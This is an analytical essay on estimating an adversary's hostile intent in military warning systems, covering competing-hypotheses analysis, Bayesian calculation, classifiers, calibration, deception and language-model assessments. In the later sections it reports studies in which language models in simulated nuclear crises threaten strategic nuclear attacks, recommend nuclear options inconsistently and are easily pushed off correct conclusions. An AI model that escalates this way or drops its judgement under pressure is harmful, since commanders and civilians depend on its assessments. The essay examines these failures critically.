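Software can separate evidence from conclusions on a large scale. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 test cases from finished documents such as research papers and accident reports. For the accident reports, company filings and records of computer failures, a language model removed the experts' verdicts and statements of cause but kept details such as times and measurements. Another AI agent then checked whether the remaining text gave away the answer. Human experts reviewed 60 of the cases and passed 92% of them, but all 60 came from biomedicine, finance and social science. The experts did not check the accident reports, which are closer to intelligence work.

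The record should also include analysts' own assumptions. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer advises analysts to list their assumptions about another country's goals and habits alongside the reports, because these assumptions often drive their judgement. If an analyst in State A believes that State B would never attack during an exercise, that belief should be listed so that a colleague can challenge it.

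### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The chapter takes its title from Heuer's method for working through a list of explanations, known as ACH. Heuer had noticed that most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest and then look for support, much like the leaders Jervis described. ACH makes analysts compare all the answers at once, in eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. State A's analysts write down exercise, dispersal, attack and the rest.
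2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including things that should have happened but have not. If State B were about to attack, would it have called up reservists by now?
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, like the table above. Go along each row and mark whether that item fits each hypothesis. An item is diagnostic if it fits some of them better than others. A fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is.
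4. Refine the matrix. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and move evidence that fits all of them to a separate list. In the State B case, the two events that raised the alarm would both drop out.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and whether any of them could be wrong or planted.
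7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the favourite.
8. Name in advance the events that would change the assessment, such as warheads leaving storage.

Step 5 is the weakest. Heuer offered the count of conflicting items as a rough ranking and insisted that the analyst, not the matrix, should decide. Software now turns that count into a calculation. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes the usual program, which converts each rating into a number and calculates an inconsistency score for every hypothesis. Suppose that four items strongly fit preparation to attack and one strongly conflicts with it, for a score of −2. The same four items are neutral about an exercise and the fifth mildly conflicts with it, for a score of −1. The exercise ranks higher because the calculation ignores the four items that favoured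 an attack.

### What the tests found

American intelligence agencies advise their analysts to use structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but researchers have rarely tested them. The psychologist David Mandel, of Canada's defence research agency, and several colleagues have run some of the most careful experiments, and found no improvement in people's probability judgements and some signs of harm.

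In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use that method (ACH) or to work as they liked. The analysts had to estimate the chance that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were among its members. The ACH-trained analysts did not follow all the steps of the method. The study found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

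The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The gap between the groups could be due to chance. The ACH users were much better at picking out the informative traits, which is the task in step 3, but this did not make their estimates more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel report that the ACH users also made less use of the tribes' sizes.

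Real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task. It was a series of criminal cases, with evidence described in words such as "likely" and informants graded for reliability. ACH users again did no better than people using their own methods, and they treated evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it supported one. In another experiment, which the two ran with a colleague, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, an error also made in the Vincennes case.

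Other teams have mostly found the same. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught 191 law students either ACH or general facts about bias, and the ACH group did no better at questioning a suspect's guilt. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tried ACH on 159 mock expert witnesses and found that it did not significantly change how they rated testimony or which evidence they chose.

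Two older and smaller experiments are more favourable. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an unsigned research review, lists a study from 2000 in which military analysts using a simplified matrix did better than intuition on one scenario, and one from 2008 in which ACH reduced bias among novices but not among experienced analysts. The review also describes a 2025 experiment in which ACH made 222 law students more confident in their verdicts but not less biased or more accurate. If that holds for intelligence analysts, it is worse for a warning system than no effect, because commanders act on how confident the analysts are.

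These experiments mostly tested how people weigh hypotheses, not whether they think of the right ones. Mandel's team told the analysts that there were four tribes, so nobody could fail by overlooking a fifth. KGB officers on the RYAN programme did overlook other explanations, because they collected signs of only one. The experiments therefore don't show whether making people write down rival explanations helps. The argument for doing so rests on past crises and logic, and a direct test could strengthen it.

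Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* defends the techniques because they force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives. That is a good reason for a decision-support system to keep the list and the table, which let a commander see where two analysts disagree. It does not justify treating the inconsistency score as a probability. Heuer suggested a better refinement, replacing the mark in each cell with the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true.

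### Who may add or remove an explanation

Years before a crisis, a programmer may have fixed the list of explanations that a system can display. If the list doesn't include the adversary acting out of fear, analysts cannot select that explanation. Users therefore need to be able to change the list.

Adding an explanation to the list should be easy. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the checklist that closes Heuer's book, recommends consulting colleagues and outside experts before cutting the list to a workable number. Pfaff expects soldiers to spend more time generating hypotheses about enemy intent as machines take over locating the enemy.

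Language models can also help here. Zhong and colleagues gave their stripped-down cases to 15 models and asked for possible explanations. Another model judged the answers, and its ranking closely matched human experts' ranking. On the accident cases, only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, outscored the explanations drawn from the investigators' reports. Letting the models use ACH and 11 other analytic techniques helped some models and hurt others. One failure was "candidate compression", in which models lose possible explanations before the final answer.

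*GroundWork* (2026) presents software that relies on an analyst to write the competing judgements and then check each against a collection of documents. The paper works through scenarios and reports expert opinions, which show that people might want the tool but not that it makes them more accurate.

An explanation should be removed from the list only if there is evidence against it. Heuer calls such hypotheses disproved and separates them from unproven ones, for which nobody has found evidence. The distinction matters most for deception, because a competent deceiver leaves few signs. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign if India were hiding its preparations.

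Language models should not remove explanations on their own. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compares fourteen leading models and finds that the models most likely to reach the right conclusion were often the easiest to push towards a different one. If an officer asked such a model whether the brigade was surely just on exercise, it might drop other explanations from the list.

A reasonable rule is that any analyst or program may add an explanation to the list, but only a named person may remove one, and they must record the evidence that disproved it. If that evidence later turns out to be wrong, the explanation goes back on the list. Deception and "none of these" always stay on the list. This rule follows from Heuer's distinction, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

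### Whether a long list blurs the warning

Commanders may object that seven explanations are harder to act on than one alarm. A hurried reader might miss that one of the seven is an attack, or wait for the list to get shorter. Heuer found that many analysts dislike discussing alternatives for similar reasons. Alternatives make a report longer and its argument less persuasive, and the reader may seize on one the analyst has rejected. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) also tends to make its users less sure of what they thought they knew. A reader prone to false alarms may fix on the attack wherever it appears in the list.

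The objection holds for very long lists and very short deadlines. Heuer thought that more than seven hypotheses might be unmanageable and suggested grouping them. A ship's crew with two minutes to identify an aircraft can't work through a matrix. Mandel's experiments used two to four hypotheses, so they do not show how long a list can get before it does more harm than good.

State A, however, has days, and its commander needs only three explanations up front, with the rest grouped under one heading. The warning can still come first: "Preparation to attack is possible. The brigade's departure and silence also fit an exercise or a defensive dispersal. Watch for warheads leaving storage and troops moving up." That takes about ten seconds to read. A single alarm would be quicker, but it would hide that the evidence does not yet distinguish between the three explanations.

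The list can group explanations that call for the same response. For example, State A might group an ordinary exercise with a local commander setting out early. It should not group dispersal with preparation to attack, because these may call for opposite responses, even though they look the most alike from outside.

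## Estimating the probability of hostile intent

Once State A's analysts have a list of explanations, they have to estimate how likely each one is. Designers can write a scoring formula by hand, build a model on Bayes' rule or train a neural network on labelled examples. Language models can also write an estimate as text, which brings its own problems. Whatever the method, the screen shows a number between 0 and 1, and a commander can't tell from the number alone whether it is a probability.

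### Threat scores

A threat score adds up warning signs, and designers often learn which signs to use from experienced operators. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* presents a model of how to assess threats from the air, based on their studies of US Navy crews.

*A Framework and Method for Intention Recognition to Counter Drones* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scores the threat from drones near an electricity substation. The software calculates how close a drone will pass if it holds its course, how soon it will get there and how high it is flying. It converts each figure to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results to get a threat score. A drone heading straight for the substation scores 1 for distance. If its arrival time and height match the designers' reference values, it scores 0.5 for each, and its threat score is 0.67.

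A score of 0.67 can help an operator decide which of twenty drones to look at first, but it does not mean a 67% chance of attack. A lost hobbyist's drone on the same course would get the same score. To support a claim of 67%, someone would have to collect many drones that scored 0.67 and count how many attacked.

Formulas like this can fail badly. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) combines a radio detector, a microphone and a camera into one threat score, which sets the alert level. The sensors start with preset weights, which are designed to change as confirmed incidents accumulate. When Bayizere fed the detectors background noise, all three correctly reported no drone, but the formula treated their confidence in that result as evidence of a drone. The resulting score of 0.68 was high enough to trigger the emergency protocol. Bayizere fixed the fault but still describes the alert thresholds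 as "explicitly uncalibrated". An engineer can catch this kind of error when the sky is known to be empty, but nobody has an equivalent check for a score that measures intent.

The rules may also assume the conclusion. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) counts a stretch of flight as attacking if the aircraft is pointed at one's own aircraft and getting closer. Attackers usually have to fly that way, but Iran Air 655 also flew towards the Vincennes. The full system also considers the type of aircraft, so it would rate a known airliner as a lesser threat, but this would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who had the type wrong.

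### Bayes' rule and State B's brigade

The departure of State B's brigade and its radio silence both fit an exercise, a defensive dispersal and preparation to attack. They do not fit equally well, however, and Bayes' rule makes use of the difference:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". P(explanation) is the prior, the probability of an explanation before considering the new evidence. It should come from the base rate, which is how often that explanation has been true in comparable situations. P(evidence | explanation) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. Dividing by P(evidence), the overall chance of seeing the evidence, makes the probabilities of the possible explanations add up to 100%.

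The priors and likelihoods below are invented, but the results follow from them.

| | Exercise | Defensive dispersal | Preparation to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of leaving garrison | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of radio silence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the brigade leaves | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Probability after it also goes silent | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.3% |

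For the first indicator, State A multiplies each prior by the chance of leaving garrison. The products are 0.27 for an exercise, 0.072 for a defensive dispersal and 0.009 for an attack, which add up to 0.351. Dividing 0.009 by 0.351 gives a 2.6% probability of attack. For the second indicator, State A multiplies the three products by the chance of radio silence, which gives 0.027, 0.036 and 0.0072, and divides 0.0072 by their total.

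An attack is now ten times as likely as it was at the start, but the most likely explanation is that State B is dispersing its forces defensively, out of fear. The two events together are 24 times as likely if State B is preparing to attack as if it is running an exercise (0.72 against 0.03). They are only 1.8 times as likely if it is preparing to attack as if it is dispersing defensively (0.72 against 0.40), so they do little to distinguish between those two explanations.

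The 0.8 in the table is the probability that a brigade preparing to attack goes silent. It is easy to misread as the probability that a silent brigade is preparing to attack. That mistake ignores the base rate and, in this case, overstates the danger about eightfold.

### How much the assumptions matter

Suppose nobody had listed defensive dispersal. If State A keeps the other two priors in the same proportion, 90 to 1, the same evidence gives a 21% probability of attack. The estimate has doubled only because one innocent explanation is missing. With a single explanation on the list, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 100% whatever the evidence. KGB officers collecting signs for RYAN were in roughly this position.

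The calculation also assumes that the two indicators are independent once the explanation is known. For example, if State A knew that the brigade was on exercise, learning that it had left garrison would not change the chance of its going silent. This assumption may be false. If State B's standing orders require every brigade to switch off its radios on leaving garrison, silence follows departure under all three explanations and adds no information, so the probability of an attack stays at 2.6% instead of rising to 10.3%. A programmer may not know State B's radio procedure, though an analyst might.

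Counting the same evidence twice has the opposite effect. If two receivers report the same silence and the software treats the reports as separate indicators, its estimated probability of an attack rises to 22%.

The prior matters even more. If State A starts with a 0.1% probability of an attack and adds the difference to "exercise", both indicators together raise it to only 1%. If it starts with 5%, taking the difference from "exercise", the probability rises to 37%, level with defensive dispersal. Two analysts who agree on every observation and likelihood could therefore report 1% and 37% because they started with different priors.

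State A can estimate the prior from its records by counting how often State B's brigades have moved out before an announced exercise and how often an attack followed. If 100 such movements all ended peacefully, the rate of attack is probably low but not necessarily zero. A true rate of 3% would produce 100 peaceful movements about one time in twenty. State A also has to choose which cases are comparable. It could count every exercise, only those during a political crisis, or only those under the present leader. Each narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases.

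Probasco and colleagues suggest that software show the past cases behind its estimates. It could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than announce a 90% chance of an uprising. The reader is then more likely to ask how many cases there were. For uprisings, they put the number at hundreds at most. For missile attacks by one particular state, there may be none, in which case the prior is a judgement and somebody should sign it.

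The entry for "none of these" is hard to update because someone has to estimate how likely each indicator, such as radio silence, is under an explanation that nobody has thought of. If State A moves 2% of the prior from "exercise" to this entry and guesses 0.5 for each indicator, "none of these" ends up at 7% and the probability of attack is slightly lower, at 9.7%. No evidence supports the 0.5, but leaving the entry out amounts to claiming that the list is complete.

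### Bayesian networks

A real warning problem has dozens of indicators, and many of them depend on each other. A Bayesian network represents these dependencies in a diagram where each event is a point and arrows run from causes to effects. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes this diagram and the network's other part, a table for each event that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. In State B's case, an arrow from "leaves garrison" to "radio silence" would represent the standing order, and the software would no longer treat the silence as fresh evidence.

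Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a military example in which fuel deliveries, vehicle movements and troop concentrations together raise the estimated chance of an offensive. These signs tend to occur together because moving troops takes vehicles, which need fuel. Military exercises produce them too. A network without arrows representing these dependencies would count one large movement as three separate pieces of evidence.

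A network can also include one's own actions, which warning systems tend to leave out. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) models a state that sends a message to deter an attack. The state's military strength affects both how explicit the message is and, directly, whether the adversary attacks. Strong states might therefore send explicit messages and suffer few attacks even if the messages had no effect. A system that learned only this correlation could advise a weak state to send an explicit message and expect the same result.

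In a Bayesian network, each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows in an event's probability table, so an event with five causes needs 32. If historical data don't provide these probabilities, experts have to guess them. A network with guessed probabilities is not much better founded than a threat score, but it is easier to challenge. An analyst who thinks attackers seldom go silent can lower the 0.8 probability that an attacker goes silent and see how the estimate of hostile intent changes.

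### Neural networks and the softmax

A neural network learns which patterns of movement go with which intent, instead of using a hand-written table. Developers train it on many tracks, which are records of position, speed and heading over time, each with a label such as "attack" or "reconnaissance". For a new track, the network gives each label a raw score, which can be any number, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into percentages. The softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2 for attack, 1 for reconnaissance and 0 for retreat become 67%, 24% and 9%.

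The percentages always add up to 100% across the network's labels, so if those three are its only labels, it will divide 100% among them even for a lost airliner, a flock of birds or a faulty sensor. The softmax also uses only the gaps between the scores, so raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same 67%, 24% and 9%. A network with weak support for every label can therefore give attack the same percentage as a network with strong support for it.

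The usual training method penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, which pushes the percentages somewhat towards accuracy. The output may therefore be roughly right for new tracks much like the training tracks. But nobody can know this without gathering the cases in which the network gave, for example, 90% and counting how many were correct. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) write in *AeroIntent* that their network's scores "rank intents rather than calibrating risk".

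A classifier's percentages also reflect how common each label was in its training data. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 16,000 samples for the drone classifier in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty*, and 2,560 of them (16%) are attacks. Suppose a network trained on this mixture, and perfectly calibrated for it, reports a 90% chance of attack. If only 1% of the drones that a real air-defence crew sees are attacking, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 32%. If only one in a thousand is attacking, it falls below 5%. A developer can make this correction in a few lines of code, but needs an estimate of the real base rate.

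### Where the labels come from

No large archive records what real commanders intended, so recent papers use substitutes, most often simulation. Chen and colleagues generated 990 drone flights from 22 computer programs, each written to carry out one of five missions: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike or escape. Each flight is labeled with its program's mission, so every drone has a definite intent from start to finish, which a real adversary may not have. Bhutia and colleagues, who also generated synthetic tracks, observe that earlier studies typically used simulated data without explaining how they produced it.

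Other teams ask experts for the labels. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception*, simulated 40 scenarios in which five ground targets move along a real road network, and had people label each target's intent. Niu and colleagues write that their labels capture the "decision-maker's cognitive experience". A network trained this way learns to predict what the experts would say. For example, Israeli analysts in September 1973 would have labelled Egypt's build-up an exercise, and a network trained on their labels would have classified it the same way.

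*Cue-Grounded Flight-Intent Understanding from Cinematic Air-Combat Scenes* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,958 short clips from Chinese air-combat films and television programmes. An AI model drafted a label and an explanation for each clip, and human annotators revised them. Xiang and colleagues argue that motion alone cannot reveal an aircraft's purpose, because similar manoeuvres can serve different ends, and that films also provide cockpit scenes and radio talk. This argument is sound, but some of their 26 categories are activities rather than intents, such as handling an engine fault. Where a clip does show a pilot's intent, a scriptwriter invented it and wanted the audience to understand it.

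Accuracy figures in this field look high, but much depends on how hard the test is. Niu and colleagues report 98.25%, and *A BiLSTM+Attention Method for Predicting the Intentions of Air Combat Targets* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.56% for air combat between pairs of aircraft. Bayizere's intent network got 94.9% on simulated flights, but a simple statistical method using eight features got 89.9%.

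Chen and colleagues made their test harder by holding back whole flight programs, which tested the network on new ways of carrying out familiar missions. Their best network scored 71.6%, and their rebuilt version of Niu and colleagues' network scored 49.8%, where guessing would score 20%. Because the data differ, these results do not refute the 98.25% figure, but they are a reason not to expect it in the field. The best network recognised 94% of strikes but only 24% of probes, which are approaches that test a boundary without committing to an attack. Misreading intent is most likely to start a fight when the approach is a probe. When the network had only the first quarter of the radar observations, its average score across the five missions dropped from 70 to 44 out of 100.

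All these networks classify short movements by single vehicles or small groups. State A has to estimate what a government intends to do with a missile brigade over several days, and none of the papers tests anything like that.

### Scoring the estimates

A tester checks calibration by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how many in each group came true. Calibration alone is not sufficient. If one in 100 brigade movements leads to an attack, a system that reports 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of the attacks.

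The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also rewards a system for distinguishing cases that end in attack from those that do not. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If State A's system gives a 10.3% chance of attack and none comes, that forecast scores 0.01. If the attack comes, it scores 0.80.

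When attacks are rare, Brier scores differ little between systems. If one of 100 brigade movements leads to an attack, a system that always reports 0% scores 0.0100, and one that always reports 1% scores 0.0099. A third system that gives 50% to the real attack and to one harmless movement, and 0% to the rest, scores 0.005. Only the third system gave useful warning of the attack, but anyone comparing only the averages could overlook its advantage of about 0.005.

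There are also too few crises to test calibration. Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance of attack in each of 20 separate crises, and that probability is correct. On average two attacks would follow, but there is a 12% chance of none and a 13% chance of four or more. A tester could wrongly conclude that the system was alarmist after seeing no attacks, or complacent after seeing four. Few states have had 20 comparable crises with one rival, and their own precautions may have prevented an attack in some of the crises they did have.

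Some papers report an "uncertainty" figure calculated without comparing predictions with actual results. Ma and colleagues measure how evenly their network spreads probability across the labels, and count a low figure as a strength. A network that gives 99% to the wrong label would have very little uncertainty by this measure.

A partial remedy is to score the system on its forecasts of observable events, such as a launch within 72 hours or warheads leaving storage by Friday. A system could answer dozens of such questions a month. The questions need careful wording. Because State B has announced a missile exercise, a launch within 72 hours might be a test firing, so a better question is whether a missile will land outside the announced range.

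A good record on routine questions does not prove that the system will be right about a rare one. A forecast of an attack can also be scored as a mistake when the government did intend to attack but postponed, as Sadat may have done in the spring of 1973. A bad record is more informative, because State A has little reason to trust a system's estimate of a surprise attack if the system cannot predict when trucks will leave a depot.

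### Deception and unfamiliar data

Suppose State B is preparing to attack and knows that State A listens for radio silence. It leaves a few operators behind to send ordinary messages while the launchers drive off. With the numbers in the table, ordinary radio traffic after the departure lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 2.6% to 0.6%, below the 1% estimated before the brigade moved.

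State A can account for faked traffic in the likelihoods. If its analysts think that a real attacker would fake the traffic half the time, the chance of hearing ordinary traffic before an attack rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the estimated probability of an attack is 1.9%. The traffic then barely changes the estimate, as it should, because an enemy can easily fake it. Signs that are hard to fake, such as moving thousands of soldiers, deserve more weight.

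*Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) models this kind of deception mathematically. A "red team" watches a "blue team" and tests hypotheses about its intentions as observations arrive. The blue team models how the red team reasons and chooses moves that lead the red team to the wrong hypothesis. Because the deception depends on guessing how the observer reasons, a state has good reason to keep its indicators and their weights secret.

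Ogîgău-Neamțiu adds that capable adversaries break their own patterns once those patterns become apparent, which undermines any method that learns from the past. Niu and colleagues' network correctly identifies 97.6% of feints, simulated attacks meant to deceive, from 12 time steps. This result looks doubtful as a guide to real combat, both because capable adversaries change their patterns and because a feint that is so easy to distinguish from an attack is unlikely to deceive anyone.

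Estimates can also go wrong without deceit when conditions change. *A novel air target intention recognition method* points out that earlier networks lose accuracy when the data they meet in use differs from their training data. Its method gives some training examples more weight than others to compensate. That can help when the mixture of familiar cases shifts, but it can't supply tactics that nobody has recorded. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue that systems rewarded in training for agreeing with existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

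Bayesian models have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. The 0.1 chance of radio silence in an exercise might come from ten years of watching State B train. If a new commander has crews practise silence every time, the 0.1 is out of date, and State A's software will raise the alarm at each exercise until someone corrects the figure.

### When a system should decline to estimate

Bhutia and colleagues believe that in high-risk settings it is better to be uncertain than wrong. Their system uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory and lets software assign belief to a group of possibilities, such as "fighter or bomber", without dividing it between them.

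The standard rule for combining evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory can give absurd results when sources conflict. Suppose one classifier assigns 99% belief to an aircraft being a fighter and 1% to a helicopter, while another assigns 99% to an airliner and 1% to a helicopter. Both assign some belief only to "helicopter", so the rule discards the rest and concludes with certainty that the aircraft is a helicopter. An alternative rule moves the conflicting belief to "unknown", which here would receive 99.99%. Bhutia and colleagues think that "unknown" gives a pilot too little to act on, so their system moves the belief to a smaller group of similar aircraft.

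To estimate intent, the system compares each new reading with its current estimate. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it discards the old estimate and starts again from the new reading. This makes sense when a pilot suddenly turns to attack, but in a warning system that watches a border for weeks, it would let one spoofed reading erase an estimate built up over that time.

Software can also withhold a probability. There is good reason to do so when the input looks unlike anything in its training data, when a sensor that the estimate depends on has failed, or when the main evidence comes from a channel the adversary controls. In Niu and colleagues' tests, their network's accuracy fell from 98% to 46% when 70% of the data were missing, but softmax probabilities still add up to 100% across the classes however much data is missing.

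For State B, the system should report a range of 1% to 37% instead of the single figure 10.3%, because reasonable changes in the prior move the estimate that far. The range is still useful, since it excludes both 0% and 100%. The system can add that the estimate depends mainly on how often State B has used exercises as cover. The commander decides separately whether a risk in that range justifies a precaution. If the range ran from near 0% to near 100%, it would be uninformative, and the system should report only that it has no estimate.

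If a system refuses to estimate intent, a commander may take the blank space for an all-clear, so the display must distinguish "no estimate" from "low probability" and should keep the evidence visible. A system could also score well in testing by refusing every hard case. Testers can prevent this by counting the refusals and scoring each one as if the system had reported the base rate.

When the software gives no estimate, a person still has to judge the adversary's intent. Probasco and colleagues consider AI systems less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis when observations are scarce, because human analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case. The software should therefore report to an analyst why it gave no estimate, such as a failed sensor or a movement with no precedent in the records, so that the analyst knows what to look for first.

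## When a language model writes the assessment

A large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, gives a commander a written assessment, whereas threat scores, Bayesian networks and classifiers give a number. Given a file of reports on State B's brigade, it can summarise them, compare the explanations and finish with something like "preparation to attack is unlikely, at about 20%". The result looks like an analyst's work, and armed forces already buy models for such tasks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence programmes that use them. One is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that Scale AI tuned for planning and adversary analysis, and another uses Anthropic's Claude to help summarise intelligence on a classified network.

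An analyst can check a summary against the reports behind it, but cannot check a judgement of what State B intends in this way. A good result is also little evidence that the judgement was sound. Pfaff points out that a plan can succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation, and a judgement of intent based on one can likewise turn out to be correct.

### What fluent prose leaves out

A language model's prose is equally fluent whether it is based on three reports or three hundred. The model may well turn "no transmissions received since midnight" into a statement that the brigade "has imposed radio silence", when a receiver had failed. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but might also remember that the receiver breaks down every winter. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, list invented facts and omissions among the weaknesses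 of current models, and point out that a model cannot tell when relevant context is missing.

Caveats in a draft assessment offer less protection than they seem to, because a model can mention a danger without allowing for it in its forecast or decision. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and write an assessment and a forecast before each move. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real move to a strategic strike. It still forecast only a nuclear threat, and the opponent went much further. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

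Developers can make the gaps easier to find by linking each sentence to the reports it is based on. A reader who checked "has imposed radio silence" would then find only a report that a receiver heard nothing. Developers can also have the model list the evidence it would expect under each explanation but did not find in the file, as Heuer advises human analysts to do. Both measures depend on someone reading the reports.

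### Asking for a probability

The simplest way to get a language model's uncertainty is to ask it for a percentage. The model generates "20%" in the same way as the words around it, and there may be no calculation behind the figure. An analyst can trace a Bayesian network's 10.3% to the prior and likelihoods that produced it. A language model can also write out a prior and likelihoods, but it generates these as text too, and its percentage may not have come from them.

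A figure produced this way can still be accurate, and we can test this by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and automated ones (bots) give probabilities for the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Given how much results vary between questions, two equally good teams would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

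Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion. ForecastBench is a running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records. The comparison is less direct than Metaculus's because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It says Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin", which fits the results up to mid-2025 but not those of 2026. Its better objection is that AI systems rely on prediction markets, so they overreact to news whenever the market does. *The copier line*, an online forum post, supports this objection by reporting that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they could see, and none demonstrably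 beat it.

The tournaments are still good evidence that a stated probability from a well-built system is informative, but they are weaker evidence about a model that an officer consults once. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots, the team lost to the professionals by 12 points a question, so the near-tie applies only to the best ten. A good average score also doesn't prove that a bot is well calibrated.

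### Public events and secret intentions

Most tournament questions concern public events whose outcomes are soon known. In early 2026, for example, Metaculus asked forecasters how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. They could look up earlier quarters, read what other people expected, and learn the answer within months. State A has no long record of surprise attacks by State B to consult, and no prediction market on the brigade's purpose. Even if one existed, its traders would know less than State A's own analysts.

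State B may send its launchers to an exercise range to mislead a model, whereas Tesla doesn't arrange its deliveries to mislead a forecasting bot. A model that is good at combining honest reports may be just as good at combining planted ones. Public forecasting questions also usually get a clear answer, which the forecasts seldom change, but a warning about State B may change what State B does.

Some forecasting skill should carry over from public tournaments to intelligence assessment, because both require starting from a base rate, giving each report its due weight and not overreacting to news. State A can test how much carries over by running its own tournament, in which its analysts and several models answer the same questions about observable events from the same classified files. This would test the models on deceptive and incomplete reporting, which public tournaments rarely contain.

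### Asking the same question again

Another way to look for uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times. The answers vary because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before the softmax turns them into percentages. Raw scores that give 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1 give about 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5, and at 0.01 the model picks the highest-scoring word almost every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the answers agree without adding any evidence.

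*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models' answers vary. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the team turned into 9,514 prompts by filling in different countries and extra sentences. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, with the options in a new order each time. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

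A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, since a model that gave its most common answer 84% or 85% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on about 43% of them. A more worrying result is that on 24% of the prompts, and 42% for DeepSeek, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have seen one of these answers, with no sign that the model could also give the other.

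Repeating the question measures the model's consistency, not its accuracy. Jensen and colleagues could not measure accuracy because their scenarios have no correct answers and they did not collect answers from human experts. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The share of runs that agree on an answer is also not the probability that the answer is right. In the invented figures for State B, defensive dispersal was the most likely explanation, and preparation to attack had a probability of 10.3%. A model that calculated these probabilities correctly and was asked only for the most likely explanation would answer "defensive dispersal" in every run. If the software then reported 100% agreement as 100% confidence, it would hide the 10.3% chance that State B was preparing to attack. The software should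 ask the model in each run for the probability of every explanation on the list, and show how much those probabilities vary between runs.

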